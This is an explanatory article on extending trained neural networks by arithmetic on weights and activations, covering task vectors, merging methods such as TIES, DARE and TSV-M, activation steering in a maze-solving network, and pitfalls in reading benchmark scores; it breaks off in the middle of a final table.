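# Extending a trained model by arithmetic on its weights and activations

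## What does it mean to extend a model by editing its internals?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers set by an automatic training process. Developers usually improve such a model by training it further, which takes data, computing time and money. Cheaper methods apply simple arithmetic to a trained model, either to its stored numbers or to the intermediate results it computes while running. Researchers have used such edits to make language models less toxic, redirect a maze-solving agent and combine several specialised models into one. It is harder to establish whether the edits also extend what a model can do, because a higher test score can mean several things.

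### Weights, activations and training

A model's weights are the numbers it stores. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever a user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. In a toy network that multiplies its input by 3 and adds 2, the weights are 3 and 2. If the input is 5, the network computes an activation of 17.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer updates this vector, called the residual stream, by adding a result computed from it and from information at earlier positions. If x is the vector before a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes, the next layer receives x + f(x). After the last layer,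 the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Because each layer adds its result to the vector, a vector that a researcher adds reaches the later layers in the same way as an earlier layer's output.

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the predictions slightly better. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm makes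 high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can grade the attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests.

Developers start reinforcement learning either from a base model or from one already fine-tuned on long worked solutions (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). A thinking model is one that has had further training of this sort and writes long step-by-step reasoning before it answers.

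### Where an edit can act

One option is to change the stored weights. The change applies to every input, lasts until someone reverses it, and does not affect the model's speed. The best-known form of this approach comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and added the difference, called a task vector, to other copies of the model.

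The other option is to leave the weights unchanged and edit the activations during a run, usually by adding a steering vector to the residual stream at some layer. An operator can switch such an edit on for one conversation and off for the next. The two options overlap a little. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that adding a vector this way amounts to giving the network a custom bias term, and networks ordinarily store bias terms among their weights.

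Researchers describe both kinds of edit as working "without retraining", but the work involved varies widely. The simplest method involves no training. Someone runs the model on two inputs, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference back in later runs. A task vector also takes only a subtraction to compute, but someone must first fine-tune the model, which can take a lot of computation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's code-writing model Codex processed 100 billion tokens during fine-tuning. Many people publish their fine-tuned models, so others can use the task vectors without repeating the training. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible fine-tuned models on one public repository and tried adding their task vectors to models already fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks.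 This raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain that required no new training.

Other methods use gradient descent, but only to train a single steering vector of a few thousand numbers while all the model's weights stay frozen. Calling this "no retraining" is fair in the sense that the model's own weights don't change. But the vector can carry information from its training data that the model lacked, so a trained vector is weaker evidence than a computed one about what was already in the model.

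Even the pure arithmetic needs some tuning. Ilharco and colleagues multiplied the task vector by a coefficient before adding it, and chose that coefficient by checking scores on held-out examples. Mini and colleagues adjusted the size of one of their edits by hand on a single maze.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that an edited model passes a test that the original failed. Four different things may have happened.

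The first possibility is elicitation, in which the edit brings out an ability the model already had but did not use. The evidence for this is that the unedited model also succeeds on those tasks when it gets a better prompt or more attempts.

In transfer, an edit gives a model an ability that another model learned in training. To show this, an experimenter needs a donor model that succeeds at the task and a receiving model that fails before the edit, even with good prompts and many attempts, but succeeds afterwards. It also helps to test a random vector of the same size as a control, because if it produces the same gain, the gain didn't come from the donor.

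Combination puts several abilities into one model. It succeeds if the combined model does about as well as each specialist model on that specialist's own tasks. Ilharco and colleagues tested this with eight image-classification tasks and a model fine-tuned for each. When they added the task vectors for two tasks, the combined model had, on average, 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight, the best combined model had 91.2%. No task in the experiment required two abilities at once.

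A new skill is success on tasks that no source model solves. For example, a plumber who speaks Portuguese can talk a Portuguese-speaking householder through a repair over the phone, which neither a plumber who speaks only English nor an interpreter who knows no plumbing could do. This is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because the experimenter has to show that every source model fails and that it fails because it lacks the ability. A single failed attempt after a bare question is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

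### Two ways to misread a score

A model can score poorly on a test because of how it formats its answers, even when the answers are correct. For example, a base model might solve 60 of 100 arithmetic problems but put only 25 of those answers in a box at the end, as the grader requires. After the others, it runs straight on and invents another question, so it scores only 25. An edit that only makes the model box its answers would raise the score to 60, which could be mistaken for an improvement in arithmetic. A fairer baseline would include a few worked examples in the unedited model's prompt so that it copies their layout, or have the grader look for the answer anywhere in the text.

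Yue and colleagues tested base models without worked examples, because examples might influence the reasoning as well as the layout. The base models often gave unformatted or nonsensical replies, but with enough sampling they also gave correct answers in the right format. Some of the gap between a base model and a trained one on the first attempt may therefore be due to presentation.

The other trap is the number of attempts. Language models pick tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Pass@1 is the success rate on one attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

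Chen and colleagues present three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The table below shows what 100 attempts would produce, before and after a hypothetical edit that makes the second problem much easier for the model and the third impossible.

| Problem | 1 attempt, before | 100 attempts, before | 1 attempt, after | 100 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
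| Add 1 to each number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Undo a code that cycles letters in threes | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The edit raised the model's score from 0.36 to 0.50 with one attempt per problem, but lowered its score with a hundred. It may still help someone who can make only one attempt, though it did not make any new problems solvable.

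In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the 200 include a correct one. With one correct sample in 200 and k = 100, it is 0.5. The simpler formula is biased and gives 0.39 when p is set to 1/200. Across all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and, by a similar measure, 70.2% with 100.

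Real training can have the same effect as the invented edit. Yue and colleagues compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add solutions that the base model lacked.

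Others dispute how general the finding is. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to how common algorithms calculate rewards. These algorithms let the model try a problem several times and reward each attempt by how far its score lies above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the average and every difference from it are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. They therefore looked for problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts, or solved only after many, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to twenty problems near that limit before applying reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by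 0.5 points.

Their procedure gives a usable test for a new skill. The model must fail all 256 attempts beforehand and succeed at least once in 256 attempts afterwards. The result itself looks more like transfer from the teacher, whose written solutions got the model past the limit.

When k is large, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Every answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition that both groups used, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. The base model had solved seven of the hardest AIME problems. Six of these were clear cases, and five of the six had at least one correct chain of reasoning.

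### From word vectors to a maze

The idea that meanings might be added and subtracted is older than current models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the vectors that a small language model had learned for words. They took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and got a vector very close to "queen". Their best set of vectors gave the right word for almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", while guessing would be right a small fraction of 1% of the time.

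The example became famous, and a good part of its force came from the way people scored it. Standard programs for the task refuse to return any of the three words in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed that restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accuracy on a widely used analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The arithmetic now completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". The subtraction had moved the vector slightly in a sensible direction, but the program had returned "queen" only because the rule excluded "king".

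In 2022, task arithmetic extended the analogy from words to fine-tuned models, keeping the form "A is to B as C is to D". But the effects of task vectors do not necessarily add up as arrows on paper do, because a network's output is not a simple sum over its weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that added task vectors can interact in ways that simple addition does not predict.

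An influential early case of editing activations used a small network that steered a mouse through a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which had 3.5 million parameters, to reach cheese that always lay in the top-right 5 × 5 squares during training. When the cheese could lie anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right region instead. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues looked for a way to influence where the mouse went.

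The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recording the activations about halfway through the network each time, and subtracting the second set from the first. If the activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the resulting "cheese vector" would be (1, 1); the real one had 32,768 numbers. The researchers then subtracted this vector at every step the mouse took in that maze. At the starting square, the subtraction necessarily gives the activations for the maze without cheese. It need not do so at other squares, but the mouse still mostly ignored the cheese. Mini and colleagues measured the effect in 100 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and found that the probability of turning towards the cheese fell substantially. Using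 random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements partly incoherent.

Turner then built a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one with a path reaching higher into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse to that corner, often in other mazes too, and it worked together with the cheese vector. Nobody could explain why adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese, why subtracting the top-right vector hardly kept it from the corner, or why too large a coefficient wrecked its behaviour.

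It is also debatable what the vectors changed. One reader suggested to Turner that the top-right vector might make the network perceive an open path to the corner without changing its goals. The team had considered a similar idea for the cheese vector, and some of their evidence supports it, since the vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was in the same place or nearby. A mouse that already perceives the cheese would also gain little from a stronger signal. But the edited mouse did not always move as it did in a maze with no cheese, so blindness to cheese cannot fully explain the effect.

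The cheese vector led the team to the algebraic value editing conjecture before Turner found the top-right vector. The conjecture is that one can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" by equally simple means. For instance, one could compute a "niceness vector" from prompts that lead to nice and less nice replies, then add it to later runs. Turner was unsure about strong versions of the conjecture. He put a 60% probability on the claim that such arithmetic could quickly remove or change a language model's values, lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later.

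The conjecture and the evidence for it both concerned goals and values. The network could already navigate a maze to the cheese or to the corner, and the vectors changed which one it went to. Mini and colleagues describe the wider class of techniques as ones that "re-use existing model capabilities". Of the vectors Turner listed as ones the team might find next in language models (truth-telling, love, accepting death and speaking French), only speaking French resembles a skill.

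## How is weight arithmetic done?

The most common use of weight arithmetic is merging, which combines several models into one. Merging requires a starting model and at least two copies of it, each fine-tuned for a different domain. Researchers often call these copies experts.

### Subtracting, scaling and adding

Suppose a starting model has just three weights, θ₀ = (1.0, 2.0, −1.0). Fine-tuning turns one copy into expert A, with weights θ_A = (1.4, 2.0, −1.3), and another into expert B, with weights θ_B = (0.9, 2.6, −1.2). A's task vector is τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ = (0.4, 0, −0.3), and B's is τ_B = θ_B − θ₀ = (−0.1, 0.6, −0.2). The zero in τ_A means that fine-tuning did not change A's second weight.

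To merge the experts, one adds the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a coefficient λ and adds the result to the starting weights:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = 1, the example gives (1.3, 2.6, −1.5). With λ = 0.5, it gives (1.15, 2.3, −1.25), which is the average of A and B.

The plain sum differs from both experts in its first and third weights. In the first, B's small decrease cancels part of A's increase. The third weight is lower in both experts than in the base model, and lower still in the sum. Researchers call these effects interference, which tends to get worse as more experts are merged.

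*Model Merging*, Crisostomi's doctoral thesis (2026), offers an explanation of why adding task vectors can work. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L, where the gradient ∇L lists how fast the error L rises as each weight increases, and η is a small step size. If fine-tuning took a single step on all the data, the task vectors for tasks A and B would be −η∇L_A and −η∇L_B. Their sum would be exactly the step gradient descent takes when training one model on both tasks. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier steps, so the match is only approximate. In Crisostomi's tests on image tasks, merging experts after one pass through their training data worked as well as merging fully trained ones.

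Subtracting a task vector, θ_new = θ₀ − λτ, moves the model away from the fine-tuned behaviour. Subtracting τ_A with λ = 1 gives (0.6, 2.0, −0.7). To make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments and subtracted its task vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered it only to 1.8%. In a related method, contrastive weight steering, researchers fine-tune two models towards opposite behaviours and subtract one model's weights from the other's.

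The formula for analogies combines addition and subtraction. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

For example, a developer may want to classify Yelp reviews as favourable or unfavourable but have labels only for Amazon reviews. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the trained model to predict the text of Amazon reviews, another to predict the text of Yelp reviews and a third to classify Amazon reviews. Suppose the first two are experts A and B from the earlier example, and the third has the task vector (0.5, 0.1, −0.3). Adding the difference τ_B − τ_A, which is (−0.5, 0.6, 0.1), to the third task vector gives (0, 0.7, −0.2) as the estimated task vector for the Yelp classifier.

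Ilharco and colleagues tried this with T5-small, a text model from Google. The Amazon classifier was right on 88.6% of Yelp reviews, the model built by analogy on 89.9%, and a model trained on Yelp labels on 91.1%. The analogy closed about half of the gap between the other two models, which was only 2.5 percentage points.

### Choosing the coefficient

To choose λ, Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, on examples kept out of both the training data and the final test. They used a single λ for the whole sum. Giving each of eight experts its own coefficient on the same grid would mean 21^8 combinations, about 38 billion. When they subtracted task vectors from image models, they used the largest λ that preserved at least 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task.

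The best λ depends on how many experts go into the sum. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) merged different subsets of seven experts made from T5-large, a bigger version of the same text model. For a plain sum, the best λ was 0.9 or 1 for pairs and 0.5 for all seven.

In a merge of eight image experts, a fixed λ of 0.4 gave an average accuracy of 60.4%, below the 65.8% from plain averaging. Tuning λ on held-out data raised the average to 70.1%, but tuning made almost no difference with the seven T5-large experts (73.5% without it and 73.3% with it).

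### Averaging whole models

Plain averaging does not need the coefficient. For k models with weights θ₁ to θ_k, the average is (θ₁ + … + θ_k)/k. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applied this to models fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings. Developers often train many such variants, keep the best one and discard the rest.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best single version reached 80.38% accuracy. Averaging the weights of all 72 versions gave 79.97%, because some training settings had produced poor models. A "greedy soup" leaves such models out. It starts with the version that is most accurate on held-out images, tries adding the others from most to least accurate, and keeps each one only if the average does no worse on those images. The greedy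 soup reached 81.03%.

An ensemble, which runs all the models on every input and averages their outputs, reached 81.19%, but it takes 72 times as much compute to run as one model. The soup takes the same compute as one model. It improved an existing ability by about half a percentage point, but it didn't combine separate abilities, because all the models in it had trained on the same task.

### TIES: trim, choose a sign, average

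Plain averaging has a drawback when the experts have different tasks. In the example, it halves B's change to the second weight merely because A has no change there. The two changes to the first weight also have opposite signs. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to deal with both problems.

TIES first trims each task vector, keeping the largest entries by absolute size (by default the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero. In tests on eleven experts, the trimmed models did about as well as the full ones. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total, so one large change can determine the sign even when several small ones have the opposite sign. Finally, it averages the changes that have the chosen sign, leaving out the zeros, and multiplies the result by λ before adding it to the starting weights. The table applies this to the example without trimming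 and with λ = 1.

| Weight | Start | A's change | B's change | Winning sign | Average of changes that agree | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | + | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Second | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | + | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Third | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | − | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The merged model has A's first weight, B's second weight and the average of their third weights. Trimming the smallest entry of each vector first would give the same result, since the only change it removes is B's −0.1, which is discarded in the vote anyway.

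TIES assumes that large changes matter more than small ones. If expert B's performance depended on its small decrease in the first weight, the merge has discarded a useful change. The vote seems to pick the wrong sign fairly often. When Yadav and colleagues merged the eleven experts, TIES averaged 66.4%. When they replaced the vote with the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks, the score rose to 72.0%, slightly above the experts' own average of 71.4%. However, someone who already has the jointly trained model has little need for the merge.

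### DARE: drop at random and rescale

DARE (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, regardless of its importance, and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, an entry of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, so its average is still 0.4. Most of a network's weights multiply inputs, and the network then adds up the products, so the average of each sum also stays the same.

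The developer then merges the thinned vectors by addition, TIES or another method. With p = 0.9, two experts both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time, so their changes overlap much less often.

A single random draw can still be far from the average. In the example with p = 0.5, A might be left with (0.8, 0, 0) and B with (0, 1.2, −0.4), and a plain sum would then give merged weights of (1.8, 3.2, −1.4). In a large network, each neuron's weighted sum has thousands of terms, so many of the random errors cancel. After dropping and rescaling, an entry δ has a standard deviation of |δ| × √(p/(1 − p)), which is three times the size of the entry at p = 0.9, so the errors are tolerable only if the entries are small.

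Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning typically changed weights by no more than 0.002, and that DARE could drop 90% of these changes with little effect, or even 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. DARE failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where the changes were around 0.03. DARE also rescales the changes it keeps, and without this step, dropping even 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably hurt performance.

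Yu and colleagues take the small, redundant changes as confirmation that supervised fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already had. In the previous section's terms, the experts' skills would then be elicited. Their inference is weak, though, because one per cent of 70 billion is still 700 million numbers, which can hold plenty of new information.

### TSV-M: working on singular vectors

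TIES and DARE treat a task vector as one long list. Most of a network's weights, however, belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. TSV-M, which Crisostomi sets out in full, uses this structure. It takes the change Δ that fine-tuning made to one matrix and splits it into simpler terms by a standard method called singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

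Each term measures how far the input points in the direction v, multiplies that by the strength σ, and adds the result to the output in the direction u. The terms run from strongest to weakest, and the first few account for most of the effect. In a small image model, keeping 3% of the terms lowered average accuracy by 1.5%.

To merge T experts, TSV-M does the following for each matrix:

1. Decompose each expert's change and keep the strongest 1/T of the terms.
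2. Put all the experts' u vectors side by side in a matrix U, their v vectors in a matrix V, and their strengths on the diagonal of a matrix Σ.
3. Replace U and V with the closest matrices whose columns are all perpendicular. If U has the decomposition PDQᵀ, its replacement is PQᵀ, and the same formula works for V.
4. Multiply the new U, Σ and the transpose of the new V, scale the product by a coefficient and add it to the starting weights.

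The third step reduces interference. If two experts' input directions are 60 degrees apart, the step turns each 15 degrees away from the other, so they become perpendicular. An input that points exactly along one of the new directions then has no effect through the other expert's term. However, both new directions differ slightly from the ones fine-tuning produced.

Dropping the weaker terms first leaves enough dimensions for the experts' remaining directions to be perpendicular. A space with n dimensions holds at most n perpendicular directions, so T experts that each keep n/T directions fill it exactly. In a test with eight image experts, plain task arithmetic kept 76.5% of the experts' accuracy. Dropping the weaker terms alone lowered this to 75.2%, making the directions perpendicular alone raised it to 82.6%, and doing both raised it to 92.3%.

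Crisostomi reports that TSV-M does not need a tuned coefficient. But it does require choosing how many terms to keep, and *AdaRank* (2025) finds that the results of such methods depend heavily on this choice. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) changes the third step by first giving more weight to the more important directions, so that the adjustment preserves them better. *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies the basic procedure to speech recognition rather than images.

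### Which models fit together

All these methods pair each weight in one model with the weight in the same place in another, so the models must have the same architecture, including the number of layers and the sizes of the matrices. If fine-tuning has added a part, such as a new output layer for classification, a developer can still merge the weights in the parts that the models have in common.

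Language models also need matching tokenizers. A tokenizer gives each token a number, and the model uses the number to look up a row in a table of vectors. If row 500 stands for "cat" in one model and "tion" in another, adding the two rows combines vectors for unrelated tokens. Some fine-tuned models have extra tokens, and the developer has to match up or remove the extra rows before subtracting the weights.

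The models should also have a common ancestor, because two networks trained separately can store the same function in different ways. For example, a network with one input x and two neurons can compute the absolute value of x. The first neuron multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. Each neuron outputs its result if that result is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so it returns 3 for an input of either 3 or −3.

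A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its input weights are (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1). It computes the same function. But averaging the two sets of input weights gives (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

Nothing ensures that separately trained networks have their neurons in the same order. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. For two layers of ten neurons, that is about 13 trillion. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid the problem because they inherit the same ordering from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly doesn't change what each neuron does.

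Alignment methods try to undo the reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) rearranges one network's neurons to match another's as closely as possible, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together so that the network still computes the same function. For a single layer, finding the best match is an assignment problem, like giving each of n workers one of n jobs at the lowest total cost, which standard algorithms can solve. In the example above, swapping the second network's neurons makes the two networks identical, so averaging them does no harm.

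Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two separately trained image classifiers so well that the error did not rise anywhere on the straight line between their weights. They also give a counterexample showing that such networks can differ by more than the order of their neurons. Even after alignment, typical activations in the two networks can differ in size, and some methods rescale activations after the merge.

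When there are more than two networks, one version of Git Re-Basin aligns each with the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an average of unaligned networks may be a bad network, and so a poor target for alignment. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one remains. Eight networks take three rounds and seven merges.

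Experts that have moved far apart are harder to merge, even if they share a common ancestor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound for two models, in which the error of their average exceeds the mean of their errors by at most K/8 times the squared distance between their weights. K measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. The squared distance between experts A and B is 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62. If every difference between their weights doubled, the bound would be four times as large.

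Ilharco and colleagues found that large steps in fine-tuning hurt merged models more sharply than they hurt the experts. An expert's training therefore affects how well it merges, and people who download experts from the internet can't control how they were trained.

### What each step costs

Adding or subtracting task vectors takes only a few operations per weight and no training data. Yu and colleagues merged models of 13 billion weights on ordinary processors, without graphics cards (GPUs). At two bytes per weight, each model takes up 26 gigabytes, so storage and memory matter more than computing speed. TSV-M requires more computation because it also has to decompose every matrix of every expert.

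Training the experts takes much more computation than the arithmetic, unless someone has already published them. When Ilharco and colleagues wrote, one public repository held over 3,000 models fine-tuned from the same version of BERT, a widely used text model. Their experiments suggest that new experts may need less training than usual. For two image tasks, the merged model's accuracy levelled off once the experts had been fine-tuned for a few hundred of the 2,000 steps.

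The remaining cost is evaluation. Trying 21 coefficients on eight tasks takes 168 test runs. The greedy soup of 72 models needs 72 runs to rank the models and up to 71 more to test the averages. Yadav and colleagues report running times that allow a comparison with training:

| Models | Fine-tuning one expert | Training one model on all tasks | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base and T5-large, 7 tasks | 15 minutes to 2 hours | about 8 hours | under 2 minutes |
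| 3-billion-weight text model, 11 tasks | 1 to 2 hours | about 24 hours on four GPUs | about 1 hour |

The search for the default TIES settings covered three levels of trimming and 23 values of λ on the larger model, 69 combinations in all. At an hour per combination, the search would have taken almost three days, while fine-tuning all eleven experts took 11 to 22 hours. The tests were also fairly quick, because the model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. A thinking model has to write out its reasoning for every question, so each trial takes longer.

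Tuning also requires held-out examples with known answers for every task in the merge. Fixed settings avoid this. On the eight image tasks, the TIES defaults (the top 20% of entries and λ = 1) scored 72.4%, compared with 73.6% for tuned settings. But those defaults came from a search on eleven other tasks with known answers.

Some developers use evolutionary search, which tests many candidate merges and makes new candidates by varying the best ones. This requires many more evaluations. Crisostomi reduces the computation needed for these evaluations by a factor of up to 50, using a method that resembles the scoring of standardised exams. The method tests each candidate on a small sample of questions and uses the answers to estimate how the candidate would have done on the full set.

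## When do added weight changes interfere with each other?

Two task vectors often keep their separate effects when added together, but this isn't guaranteed. The explanations for why addition works also indicate when it should fail.

### Why addition works at all

Whether added weight changes interfere depends partly on linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if the error stays about as low everywhere on the straight line between their weights as it is at the two ends. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier findings that points between two networks can be as accurate as the networks themselves if the two share part of their training, but that accuracy can collapse if they share none. Experts fine-tuned from one pretrained model share all of its pretraining, so they meet the first condition.

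This explains why averaging often does little harm, but it applies only to the points between two models. The average of experts A and B, θ₀ + 0.5(τ_A + τ_B), is the midpoint of the line between them, but the full sum, θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B, is not on that line.

A second argument covers the sum as well, provided the changes are small. Let g(x) be the list of rates at which the output for input x rises as each weight increases. A small change τ then alters the output by roughly τ · g(x), which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. With two task vectors,

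f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ_A · g(x) + τ_B · g(x)

so the total change is the sum of the separate changes. Mathematicians call this a first-order expansion, because it ignores any effect that comes from multiplying two changes together.

When two weights change together, the effect on the output can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a toy network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and the result by a weight of 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.2. Raising both gives 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51, only 0.01 more than the sum of the separate effects would give. If each weight rises by 1 instead, the separate effects are 3 and 2, which would give 11, but the network outputs 3 × 4 = 12. The changes are ten times as large, and the interaction between them is a hundred times as large.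 Real networks also multiply by one layer's weights after another's, which is one reason experts that have moved far from the starting model merge badly.

### When each vector acts only on its own inputs

The merged model can perform badly even if the changes add up perfectly. If B's vector shifts the output on A's inputs, every answer the merged model gives on task A includes that shift. Good merging requires a stronger property, weight disentanglement, which Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. A disentangled model gives the same output on an input from task A as it would with A's vector alone, and the same output as the starting model on an input from none of the tasks.

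Under the first-order expansion, adding B's vector doesn't change the model's output on task A if τ_B · g(x) = 0 for every input x from that task. The task vectors from the previous section were τ_A = (0.4, 0, −0.3) and τ_B = (−0.1, 0.6, −0.2). Suppose g(x) = (2, 1, 2) for some input from task A. B's vector then changes the output by −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, although it changes all three weights and moves the first in the opposite direction to A's. For another input with g(x) = (1, 0, 0), B's vector lowers the output by 0.1, while A's raises it by 0.4. Interference therefore depends on the inputs as well as the vectors. Methods such as TIES compare task vectors weight by weight, so they can't account for the effect of the inputs.

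In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) measured weight disentanglement in image models by counting how often the merged model classified an image differently from a model with only the relevant task vector. They tested models pretrained on labelled images, unlabelled images, and images with captions. All of them had a region around the starting weights where such disagreements were rare, and the region was most pronounced in CLIP, the model trained on captions. The researchers conclude that pretraining in general produces disentanglement.

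That conclusion needs some caution, because the region includes the starting point. If both coefficients are zero, the models being compared are identical and must give the same outputs. The best coefficients in these experiments were between 0 and 0.15. Each task also had its own final classification layer, which the researchers trained before fine-tuning the rest of the network, and this layer accounted for most of the merged models' accuracy. For one model pretrained on labelled images, the layer alone gave an average accuracy of 80.7%. Adding eight task vectors raised this to 81.7%, while the separate experts averaged 91.7%. For a CLIP model, the task vectors raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8%, while the experts averaged 92.9%. So the first merge kept about a tenth of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning the rest of the network, and the second kept about half.

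Liu and colleagues propose that disentanglement comes from a network using separate internal features for different tasks. If it recognises cars with one set of features and reads digits with another, a change to the first set won't affect digit reading. They prove that this separation is enough for disentanglement under the first-order expansion, but say that it rarely holds in practice. It fails most obviously for similar tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of their image task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, and that the largest overlaps were between tasks that involve reading digits, including traffic sign recognition.

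Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight-change matrix towards being perpendicular. On the largest of three CLIP models, this raised the accuracy of an eight-task merge from 84.1% to 88.2%. The merged model's accuracy also rose from 89.19% to 100.08% of the experts' accuracy, which they interpret as almost no interference. But dividing the merged scores by these ratios implies that the experts' average accuracy on their own tasks fell from about 94% without the penalty to about 88% with it, so the ratio rose partly because the experts got worse.

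### Joint training as the yardstick

Crisostomi argues that adding task vectors approximates a step of joint training, and *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) gives the error in this approximation. If each expert takes one step of size η on all its data and the merge uses coefficient λ, the merged model exactly matches one trained jointly for one step of size λη on the sum of the tasks' errors. After more steps, the two models differ by a term proportional to η², plus smaller terms.

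This example shows where the difference comes from. Two tasks each have an error of ½(w − 1)², which is lowest when the weight w equals 1. The weight starts at 0, η is 0.5 and λ is 1.

| Steps | Each expert's weight | Sum of the two task vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
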